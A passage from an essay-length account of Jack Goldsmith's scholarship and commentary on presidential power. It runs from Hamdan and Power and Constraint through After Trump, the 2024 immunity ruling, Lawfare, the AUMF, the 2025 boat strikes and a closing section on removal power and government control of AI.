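Two years after *Hamdi*, the White House suffered a much heavier defeat in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). The Court struck down the military commissions that Bush had set up on his own authority to try terrorism suspects. It also held that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets a minimum standard for the treatment of prisoners, applied to the conflict with al Qaeda. This holding alarmed officials because the War Crimes Act could make a breach of the article a federal crime. Goldsmith thought the ruling "legally erroneous" but "hugely consequential". In September 2006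 Bush finally asked Congress to authorize commissions, which it promptly did.

The sequence supports Goldsmith's view that the defeat was unnecessary, because Congress agreed within weeks to something the White House had declined to request for almost five years. It is weaker evidence that the presidency had lost power, since Bush ended up with commissions that were harder to challenge because they rested on a statute.

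Cole, a Georgetown law professor who was then helping to sue the government over the wiretapping, admired Goldsmith's courage but thought his quarrel with Addington was mostly about "style and prudence". Goldsmith praised the 2006 statute as a step toward a sounder legal footing, though it stripped Guantánamo prisoners of the right to challenge their detention in court, allowed some coerced testimony and protected CIA interrogators from prosecution for past acts. Cole argued that if Congress could solve the problem by approving the policy, Goldsmith had no objection to the policy itself.

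Cole's more fundamental criticism concerned Goldsmith's complaint in the book that the war had been "lawyered to death". Goldsmith argued that criminal laws passed since the 1970s, which Roosevelt had not faced, had left officials too frightened of prosecution to use good judgment. Cole replied that Goldsmith never showed that Roosevelt consulted Congress *because* he was free of such laws, and that Addington would hardly have become more diplomatic with fewer restraints. Cole argued that the White House had to listen to Goldsmith only because torture and unauthorized wiretapping were crimes.

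Cole overstates in accusing Goldsmith of proposing to erase those laws, since Cole also complains that Goldsmith never named one he would repeal. But Cole was right about the source of the OLC's leverage, and Goldsmith has since supplied evidence for it. In *The Relative Insignificance of the Immunity Holding in Trump v. United States*, a speech at the University of Michigan, Goldsmith (2024) recalled that senior officials had been ready to resign over Stellar Wind in March 2004, and that many of them told him at the time that a main reason was fear of a criminal investigation.

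### *Power and Constraint*

Goldsmith predicted in 2007 that Bush's overreach would hurt later presidents, because Congress and the courts would no longer trust them. Barack Obama campaigned against Bush's counterterrorism policies but kept most of them after taking office. He ended the CIA's interrogation program and secret prisons, but he continued military detention, military commissions and broad surveillance, and he greatly increased the number of drone strikes. *Power and Constraint* (2012) is Goldsmith's explanation of why Obama kept most of Bush's policies.

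Many scholars thought the continuity proved the president was now beyond legal control. Goldsmith argued that Obama could keep Bush's policies because other institutions had already changed them. Reporters exposed secret programs, and advocacy groups used what they learned to bring lawsuits. Judges ruled against the president in wartime more often than ever before, and Congress rewrote the rules for interrogation, commissions and surveillance. Inside the executive branch, inspectors general investigated and thousands of lawyers reviewed operations. He called this arrangement, in which many people watch one, the "presidential synopticon". It reverses the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed so that one guard could watch all the inmates.

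The watchers can legitimize a policy as well as stop it. When a court upholds part of a program, or Congress authorizes it with limits, the president loses some freedom of action, but the policy becomes much harder for opponents to attack. The policies Obama inherited in January 2009 had been through that process.

In *Power and Constraint* (2012), a lecture with the same title as the book, Goldsmith listed other reasons for the continuity. Any president gets the blame for an attack, reads frightening intelligence that the public never sees, and inherits two centuries of precedents in favor of executive power. Presidents also inherit staff. Obama kept Bush's defense secretary and FBI director, and the new CIA director's deputy had helped to run the interrogation program. But Goldsmith considered the outside checks the most important cause, and pointed out that they had restrained Bush's policies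 but also limited Obama's attempts to undo them, as when Congress stopped him from closing Guantánamo.

The end of the CIA program illustrates this. In 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which closed a loophole in the law on interrogation. Bush signed it with a statement that many people took as a claim that he could disregard it. By Goldsmith's account, the CIA nevertheless told the White House late that year that it had read the law itself, had concluded that the program was now illegal, and would not continue it. Under the unitary executive theory, on which the president controls the whole executive branch, Bush could have imposed his own reading on the agency, but he did not.

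The most searching review was *Stochastic Constraint* (Katyal 2013), by Neal Katyal, who had argued and won *Hamdan* and later served as Obama's acting solicitor general. He objected that most of these checks operate after the president has acted. A president who acts first sets the point from which everyone else bargains, so a bold enough claim can shift the final settlement in the president's favor even if courts and Congress cut it back. Katyal doubted that judges would be so assertive again. He also noted that Goldsmith had made public trust part of the system. If people scrutinize a president they see as a warmonger more closely than one they see as peaceable, a popular president may escape scrutiny altogether.

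Katyal preferred the example of Truman, who told Congress the morning after he seized the steel mills that it was free to choose another course. Katyal was in effect holding Goldsmith to the argument of *The Terror Presidency* that the president has a duty to go to Congress on his own initiative.

Goldsmith replied that James Madison had also expected the branches to check each other largely by reacting, and that each reaction serves as a warning to the next president. He added that checks can be too strong as well as too weak, and claimed only that the system produced accepted policies, not that it produced the right ones. This answers the point about Madison well but deals poorly with secrecy. The *Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, more than four years after Bush had authorized it, and neither the courts nor the public could react to it before then. At the 2012 lecture,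 an audience member also raised the problem that nobody had faced legal consequences for torture. The accountability Goldsmith describes forces presidents to explain and change what they do, but it rarely leads to punishment.

### *In Hoffa's Shadow*

Goldsmith's next book on government power was also about his family. In June 1975, when he was twelve, his mother married Charles "Chuckie" O'Brien, a longtime aide to Jimmy Hoffa, the former leader of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. Six weeks later Hoffa disappeared from a restaurant parking lot outside Detroit. The FBI came to suspect O'Brien of driving him to his killers. Goldsmith revered his stepfather as a teenager, but later changed his name and cut off contact as he began his legal career. *In Hoffa's Shadow* (2019) investigates whether the FBI's suspicion was justified.

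The inquiry began at the OLC. While reviewing Stellar Wind, Goldsmith read a 1967 Supreme Court decision on the government's use of hidden microphones, which near its end cited two other cases, *O'Brien v. United States* and *Hoffa v. United States*. He describes the moment in *Excerpt from Jack Goldsmith, "In Hoffa's Shadow"* (2019), published in *Harvard Magazine*. A jury had convicted O'Brien of stealing a marble statue of St. Theresa from a customs warehouse in Detroit. The American Interest's *In Hoffa's Shadow* (2020) recounts that the FBI had illegally spied on O'Brien in the early 1960s and that the Supreme Court vacated his conviction.

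Goldsmith had grown up seeing the government's case against his stepfather as an outsider. While working in the government, he read secret legal arguments for listening to Americans without a warrant and found that earlier officials had done something similar to a member of his family. The experience made him more suspicious of government overreach and more willing to doubt what the FBI had let people believe about O'Brien.

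Goldsmith studied court records and FBI wiretap transcripts and interviewed dozens of agents, prosecutors and Hoffa experts, according to Harvard Law School's *Law professor digs into the case to possibly solve the mystery*. O'Brien's alibi was not airtight, but it checked out well enough that the FBI never charged him. Goldsmith came to believe the accusation was false.

Goldsmith did not find out who killed Hoffa, as The Christian Science Monitor's *A son probes his stepfather's ties to Jimmy Hoffa* points out. This limits what he could prove, because the surest way to clear O'Brien would be to establish what happened. Goldsmith also had a personal stake in the investigation, since he felt guilty about having abandoned O'Brien. The part about surveillance is stronger because the bugging was illegal whatever O'Brien did in 1975.

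### *After Trump*

In his two earlier books on the presidency, Goldsmith had assumed that presidents cared at least somewhat about looking lawful, but Donald Trump often did not. Goldsmith wrote *After Trump* (2020) with Bob Bauer, Obama's former White House counsel and later Goldsmith's partner in a newsletter. The book offers more than fifty proposals in fourteen chapters. Much of the restraint on presidents since Watergate had come from norms, customs that no court enforces. Bauer and Goldsmith wanted to turn some of them into law while keeping the presidency powerful.

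Tax returns are the simplest case. Presidents had released theirs voluntarily for decades, but Trump refused. In *Reining in growing powers of the presidency* (2020), a Harvard Gazette interview, the two men described a law that would require the president to release each return by April 15, with no extensions, and would also cover relatives in senior government jobs. If the president refused, the Treasury secretary would have to hand the returns over, and if the secretary refused too, Congress could go to court.

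They also proposed making it a crime to use a pardon as a bribe or to obstruct justice. The Constitution gives Congress almost no say over whom the president pardons, but a law against corrupt bargains would punish the bargain and leave the pardon in force. They also wanted to stop presidents from choosing loyalists to fill vacancies among inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct within agencies. According to Howell and Moe (2020) in *Reforming the Presidency*, the temporary replacement would have to be a Senate-confirmed inspector general from another agency or a senior official with at least three years' experience at the agency with the vacancy.

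Of these three, only the protection of inspectors general has made much progress. By May 2023, when Goldsmith (2023) reviewed the reforms in *The Failure of Presidential Reform for a Second Trump Presidency*, Congress had passed new limits on removing and replacing inspectors general, modest changes to budget law, and the Electoral Count Reform Act, which tightened the procedure for certifying presidential elections. He called the act the major exception to a record of failure. Congress had done nothing on tax returns, corrupt pardons or presidents' financial conflicts of interest, and bills on emergency powers and war powers had stalled. Republicans saw many of the proposals as attacks on Trump, and the Biden administration quietly resisted some that would have limited its own powers.

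Congress had enacted a reform requiring the president to give notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, but soon after returning to office in January 2025, Trump fired seventeen of them without complying.

About 40 percent of the book concerns the Justice Department, and nearly all the remedies there are internal rules, which a later attorney general can rewrite. The political scientists Howell and Moe had warned that an authoritarian president would simply change these rules, so they would bind only presidents who did not need them. Howell and Moe thought Bauer and Goldsmith had ruled out stronger measures, such as prosecutors the president cannot control, because they accepted the Supreme Court's current reading of the Constitution. By 2023, Goldsmith had largely conceded their point about a defiant president, writing that legal reform "can only do so much".

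Goldsmith and his co-author, Bauer, disagreed about whether to prosecute Trump for his actions as president. Goldsmith thought prosecution would be lawful but unwise, because the crimes were uncertain and each new administration might start investigating the last. Bauer answered that if a sitting president cannot face charges and a former one should not, presidents have immunity for life. A special counsel did charge Trump in 2023 over his attempt to overturn the 2020 election, and the case led to the ruling that is the subject of Goldsmith's most important recent article.

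### The immunity ruling

In *Trump v. United States* (July 2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within his exclusive constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court had created "a law-free zone around the President". Goldsmith disagreed, first in the Michigan speech and then in "The Presidency After Trump v. United States" (2025), in the *Supreme Court Review*. He thought the immunity itself was among the less important parts of the decision.

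A president can hardly commit a serious crime alone. If he orders soldiers to assassinate a rival, they can go to prison even if he cannot, and the fear of that makes subordinates refuse. But Goldsmith also argued that, long before 2024, an unscrupulous president could get around this obstacle by pardoning his subordinates or having the OLC write an opinion that served as an "advance pardon". He pointed out that the interrogation opinions had worked this way, since Obama's attorney general thought them appalling but declined to prosecute anyone who had relied on them in good faith. If a president already had these tools, immunity added little.

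The argument is convincing about subordinates but less so about the president himself. Nobody knows whether a president can pardon himself, and an official opinion protects him only if he can find a lawyer willing to write it. Before the ruling, a president planning a crime had to take some risk that a self-pardon would be invalid and that no lawyer would write the opinion, but for at least some crimes he no longer has to take those risks.

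Goldsmith was more worried by the Court's reasoning. Trump had pressed Justice Department officials to help him overturn the election and had threatened to fire the acting attorney general. The Court ruled that Congress could not make this a crime, because the president has "exclusive authority" over federal investigations and prosecutions and broad power to remove officials. In the interview *Jack Goldsmith on Trump v. United States and Executive Power* (Rozenshtein, Goldsmith and Patja, 2025), Goldsmith said that neither side had made this argument in its briefs and that he had never seen it made anywhere. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Presidents had long inferred from this duty that they had some discretion over which cases to bring, but the Court had never before held that Congress could not limit that discretion.

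Trump's order on TikTok shows what might follow from the 2024 immunity ruling. Congress had banned the Chinese-owned video app, and the Supreme Court had upheld the ban. On his first day back in office, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days and to assure companies that they faced no liability. In *The President's Favorite Decision*, a February 2025 essay for Executive Functions, Goldsmith noted that the Court had rejected a presidential power to suspend laws in 1838. He wrote that the immunity ruling gave the order "at least a wobbly leg to stand on", but he doubted that the justices would go that far.

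He had predicted that government lawyers would constantly cite the decision to expand presidential power. In 2026 he reported in the Executive Functions article *The Fate, to Date, of Trump v. United States* that they had done so less than he expected. The Supreme Court had not relied on the decision in any majority opinion or order. Only two of the OLC's 23 published opinions cited it, both in passing, and most of the government's many citations in Supreme Court filings supported uncontroversial points. Goldsmith still thought the decision had encouraged the administration's boldest claims, but conceded that the effect was hard to measure, partly because many OLC opinions remain secret.

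His view of what restrains a president had changed a good deal since 2012. Many of the watchers in *Power and Constraint* worked for the president, and the book's optimism depended on their being able to refuse him without losing their jobs. The CIA could refuse to run Bush's interrogation program because Bush let it. A president who claims the power to fire any official, and uses it on inspectors general, can dismiss much of the synopticon.

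In 2012 Goldsmith wrote that the system would keep working only if people remained skeptical that it worked. At that time, though, he could point to a broad consensus among Congress, the courts and two presidents of different parties. In the Michigan speech he said that Americans no longer agreed on basic facts about what their presidents had done, and that if they elected a president indifferent to law and custom, there was "not much" the Constitution could do to prevent illegality.

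## Lawfare and Executive Functions, 2010 to the present

On September 1, 2010, about eighteen months before *Power and Constraint* came out, Goldsmith started a blog called Lawfare with Benjamin Wittes, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, and Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas. Wittes (2010), in *Welcome to Lawfare*, described its subject as the "nebulous zone" where actions to protect the nation meet its laws. He expected to cover topics as different as cybersecurity, targeted killing and the Alien Tort Statute.

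The word "lawfare" came from Charles Dunlap, an Air Force lawyer, who defined it in 2001 as the use of law as a weapon of war. Goldsmith traced its history in an early post, which The American Prospect (2010) quotes. Dunlap mainly meant the dishonest use of legal principles by weak enemies to constrain America, though he later widened the term to cover any use of law in place of military means. The founders added their own meaning. Wittes wrote that America "remains at war with itself over the law governing its warfare with others", and admitted that this was not the normal usage. The American Prospect replied that the original sense fitted the Bush and Obama administrations rather well, since both had treated the law as a tool for winning.

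The founders thought there was no blog for serious discussion of law and security. Academic journals were also too slow, and Chesney complained that debates had often moved on before scholars could influence them. Goldsmith still hesitated. He said in Harvard Law School's *All's Fair in Lawfare* that he had seen blogging as a "less rigorous discipline" than the scholarship he valued, but had come to find it useful for trying out ideas.

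Lawfare's early audience was small and well placed. *Happy Birthday Lawfare* (Wittes, Chesney and Goldsmith, 2011) reported 368,000 visits in the first year and listed judges, congressional staff and deployed soldiers among the readers. Outside contributors soon included Mark Martins, an Army brigadier general, who wrote five posts on the military's attempt to build the rule of law in Afghanistan.

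Lawfare became a mass publication under Trump, when its writers turned from Guantánamo to the Mueller investigation and the limits of presidential power. In early 2017 Trump tweeted a line from a Lawfare post that criticized the reasoning of the appeals court that had blocked his travel ban, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lawfare Blog*. Wittes (2020) reported in *Lawfare Turns Ten* that by September 2020 the site had received 6.2 million visits that year and its podcasts were reaching 1.4 million people a month. It dropped "blog" from its web address in 2023, partly because some databases exclude blogs. In *The Situation*, Wittes (2025) described Monday editorial meetings of more than twenty people, a team of court reporters, and a fellow in Kyiv. Foundations and readers fund the site, which does not rely on advertising.

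### The quarrel over Lawfare's outlook

Lawfare takes no institutional positions, but in *September 11 and the History of Lawfare*, Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes (2021) acknowledged that as its founders they had shared a "relatively conservative sensibility" on terrorism. Much of their early writing defended what they called the settlement of the Obama years, under which the United States could be at war with a terrorist group as well as a state. The war extended across borders to wherever its participants went, and American forces could strike in a country that was unwilling or unable to deal with the threat itself. Secret CIA prisons and harsh interrogation were ruled out. Obama's officials liked this work, but many advocates and scholars outside the government thought it made Bush's policies more palatable.

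Trump's election sharpened that complaint. Wittes, now alarmed, wrote that the left had "serially cried wolf" about earlier presidents. A longtime reader answered on Just Security, a rival and generally more liberal site, that critics of warrantless wiretapping, secret killings and impunity for torture had been "anticipating" the wolf. They had criticized the people then in power, but had also warned about what a worse president could do with the same precedents.

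Another post on Just Security, from March 2017, dealt with Goldsmith more directly. He had called the attorney general's withdrawal from part of the Russia investigation "a hugely important step toward inevitable accountability" and had written that he worried more about the Trump presidency being too weak than too strong. The post objected that he was counting small concessions as major successes for oversight. Its writers welcomed Lawfare's criticism of Trump but did not think the old disagreements had gone away.

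The critics' warning has held up better than Goldsmith's confidence of 2017, as his later writing on presidential lawlessness suggests. But their argument is weaker against the settlement as a whole, because Congress and the courts had helped make it and some of its rules, such as the ban on harsh interrogation, limited the president.

### Following one statute for two decades

Much of that settlement rested on the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), which Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines were responsible for the attacks or harbored those responsible. It does not mention detention, military trials or groups that might join al Qaeda later.

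Bradley and Goldsmith set out a way to fill those gaps in "Congressional Authorization and the War on Terrorism" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2005). They started from the statute's words and compared them with earlier authorizations, including declarations of war. They then asked what presidents had done in those wars and what the international laws of war permitted. The main opinion in *Hamdi* had reasoned similarly, holding that Congress had authorized the detention of enemy fighters because detention is such an ordinary part of using force.

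They used the same method to determine which new enemies the statute covered. A country that enters a war on the enemy's side becomes a co-belligerent, and the other side may attack it. By analogy, the statute would cover a terrorist group that joined al Qaeda in fighting the United States, but not a group that had no part in that fight, however dangerous it was. The analogy is sensible, but its use is hard to check. Countries usually enter wars openly, whereas terrorist groups split, change their names and conceal their alliances, and the executive branch decides, often in secret, which of them have joined the fight.

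By the Obama years, officials were treating al Qaeda's offshoots as "associated forces" covered by the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF). Goldsmith, his two Lawfare co-founders and Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor, proposed that Congress write a new authorization with a formal process for adding groups. In *Reactions to Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on the AUMF*, Goldsmith argued that this would make the targeting list more transparent to Congress and the public. He saw no reason for Koh, his old opponent on customary law, to object to that. Others dismissed the proposal as radical because it assumed a very long war.

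Congress did not act, and in 2014 Obama applied the 2001 statute to the Islamic State, which had broken with al Qaeda and was fighting it in Syria. The co-belligerent theory cannot easily explain that decision. Goldsmith and Bradley (2016) pointed out in *Obama's AUMF Legacy* that Obama had said for years that he wanted to repeal the statute, yet he left it as the legal foundation for an indefinite conflict. In the abstract, reprinted in International Law Reporter's *Bradley & Goldsmith* (2016), they added that his administration tended to read unsettled international law in favor of presidential discretion.

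In *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, Goldsmith (2026) judged the statute "not terribly important today" for four reasons. The United States holds almost no terrorism detainees any more, and some of the terrorist threats have withered. Congress has approved and managed the long war by other means. And presidents have developed "robust" theories that let them use force under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out their powers.

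The last of these has the widest consequences, and Goldsmith had been writing about it for years. In March 2021 he testified to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) about the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law meant to stop presidents from fighting for more than sixty days without congressional approval. Presidents had come to read the sixty days as permission, and had decided that the clock ran only during extended engagements that put American troops at serious risk. After the June 2025 strike on Iran, Goldsmith (2025) wrote in *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional* that the constitutional text was unclear. He thought it plausible that the framers had relied mainly on Congress's control of money and the standing army. On that reading the strike was lawful, because the president had used forces that Congress gave him without conditions.

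Two weeks after the anniversary essay, Wells Dixon, a lawyer who has represented Guantánamo prisoners, argued the opposite in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*. Successive administrations, he wrote, had stretched the statute beyond any reasonable reading to fight a worldwide war with no end in sight (Dixon, 2026). Goldsmith and Dixon can both be right, since a president who rarely needs the statute can still revive it, which is a reason to repeal it. But if Goldsmith is right about Article II, repeal would restrain a president very little. That conclusion is awkward for Goldsmith, because the 2005 article assumed that a president's wartime powers depend a good deal on what Congress has authorized.

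### A newsletter on the presidency

Goldsmith's second publication, the Executive Functions newsletter, has a narrower subject. He started it with Bob Bauer, his co-author on *After Trump*, around the beginning of Trump's second term. Their first post, *Welcome to Executive Functions*, is undated, but it treats Trump's plans for the office as "pledges", and Goldsmith was publishing essays there by February 2025. In the post, Bauer and Goldsmith promised to put events in legal and historical context, keep analysis apart from opinion and admit mistakes, and warned that they would not always agree.

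Everything in the Executive Functions newsletter is free. Paid subscribers also get group video calls with the two men, who use the money for editorial and administrative help and take none themselves. They originally planned to publish one essay every Monday. By May 2025 the newsletter also had a podcast, and by 2026 it had a daily news roundup, an executive editor and five student contributors.

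Goldsmith has criticized others besides Trump. In October 2026, after Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin proposed sending young people a "deterrence message" about working for the administration, he called her remarks imprudent and the Republican reaction hypocritical. Eight days later he wrote that the Justice Department's third attempt to prosecute Comey, his ally in the Stellar Wind dispute, would fail because the statute of limitations had expired.

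### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the American military began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs from Venezuela. The Coast Guard had previously stopped such boats and arrested the crews. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the crews were combatants. Many legal scholars thought the killings were murder. The OLC, which the White House had largely ignored until that summer, wrote a classified memo approving the campaign.

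In October Goldsmith explained why that memo mattered so much. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* returns to the argument about advance pardons in *The Terror Presidency* and explains why OLC opinions protect the officials who rely on them. Goldsmith gave three reasons. The first is the OLC's authority within the executive branch. The second is a defense called entrapment by estoppel, under which the government may not tell someone that an act is legal and then punish him for it. The third is that each administration's Justice Department has a reason to honor the opinions of the last one. If it prosecuted people who had relied on them, officials would stop trusting its own advice and perhaps stop seeking it.

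Military law requires an officer to obey orders but also to refuse one that is plainly illegal, such as an order to kill a civilian. The OLC's approval of the operation removes this dilemma, because he can then obey without much fear of a trial.

Goldsmith doubted that the shield would be enough this time, because a later Democratic administration might see no reason to respect the opinions of one that had shown so little respect for legal norms. He therefore expected Trump to issue hundreds and possibly thousands of pardons near the end of his term to people who had not yet been charged.

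Brad Wendel, a Cornell professor of legal ethics, accepted most of this and examined its weakest point, which is that the defense works only if the person's reliance on the advice was reasonable. In *Golden Shields*, written when the strikes had killed 76 people, he imagines a Navy lieutenant who flies a helicopter armed with missiles. A court could hardly expect the lieutenant to second-guess a senior Justice Department lawyer, so it would ask only whether something in the situation should have prompted further questions. Wendel concluded that the defense would probably succeed even if the memo was poor. He thought this increased the OLC's responsibility, because no opposing lawyer or judge tests its advice before people act on it.

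Goldsmith wrote about a limit to this protection a few weeks later. On November 28 the *Washington Post* reported that two men had survived the first attack, on September 2, and were clinging to the wreck when a second strike killed them. In *A Dishonorable Strike*, published in Executive Functions, Goldsmith conceded that one could imagine stretching the president's constitutional powers to cover the campaign, and even, though unconvincingly, the law of armed conflict. But he could see "no conceivable legal justification" for killing the survivors. The Pentagon's manual forbids attacks on people left helpless by shipwreck, and American rules against killing disabled enemies go back to the Civil War.

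According to the *Post*, the commander had argued that the men might have called other traffickers to rescue them. Goldsmith answered that this was the wrong test, because the manual protects survivors unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape. If the report was accurate, he wrote, the second strike appeared to be murder, and the commander had a duty to refuse any order to carry it out. He did not believe even this OLC could approve the strike afterward, since its memo apparently assumed that the laws of war governed the campaign, and those laws protected the two men. That left a pardon as the remaining way to protect those involved from prosecution.

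A critic on Just Security called Goldsmith "only half right" for saying that Trump's indifference threatened to hollow out the law. The critic argued that the law had been hollow for years because earlier administrations had kept their legal reasoning secret and fought to keep judges from reviewing it. Goldsmith had already conceded much of this, writing that the OLC's precedents on the use of force offered "no meaningful legal check on the president" and that Bush and Obama had also used its opinions to clear the way for new kinds of warfare. He still thought that lawyers in those administrations had worked within limits, and the second strike is his clearest example of an act that exceeded them.

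### Removal power and artificial intelligence

Goldsmith's podcast interviews show less of his own opinion, because he mostly asks questions. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court held that the president could fire two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although Congress had allowed their removal only for cause. The decision was a victory for the unitary executive theory. In October 2026 Goldsmith discussed the decision with Caleb Nelson, a University of Virginia professor who had written the paper "Against the Dictatorial Presidency". Nelson is a prominent originalist, someone who interprets the Constitution by its original meaning, so a liberal method of interpretation could not explain his opposition.

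In *Caleb Nelson on Slaughter and the "Dictatorial Presidency"* (Goldsmith 2026), Nelson criticized the ruling, arguing that the Court had picked an extraordinarily dangerous time to overturn precedent and had relied on claims about the First Congress that historians have refuted. He also thought Reagan-era Republicans had political reasons to like the theory, since they expected to win the presidency more often than Congress. Goldsmith said that, whatever the theory's political origins, its conservative supporters have "a kind of theological commitment to it almost". He called Nelson's article "a bit of a takedown" and asked why the decision was "perhaps" a poor reading of Article II, without agreeing that it was.

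On December 8, 2025, the day the Court heard the case, Goldsmith had discussed the practical side of presidential control with Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor. Rozenshtein argued that the power to fire agency heads does not let one person direct some three million civilian employees, but that artificial intelligence might. Officials could have to clear their decisions with an "oracle" trained on the president's preferences. In Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubted that such a system could have predicted what Trump wanted done about the survivors of the September boat strike. He asked what would happen to the facts that presidents learn when agencies deliberate, and he was "very skeptical" that the government had the competence to build the oracle within three to five years. He did accept that AI would help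 the White House extract information from agencies and give them orders. In May 2026 he talked about AI safety with Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis. Goldsmith was more definite in CastFox's *Executive Functions Chat*. He did not believe that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had really wanted regulation when he asked Congress for it. He also thought it "inevitable" that the government would take control, though not necessarily ownership, of the most advanced AI, because of its dangers and competition with China. He left open what legal form that control would take. That October he discussed the 1925 American ban on helium exports and what it might suggest about controlling AI.
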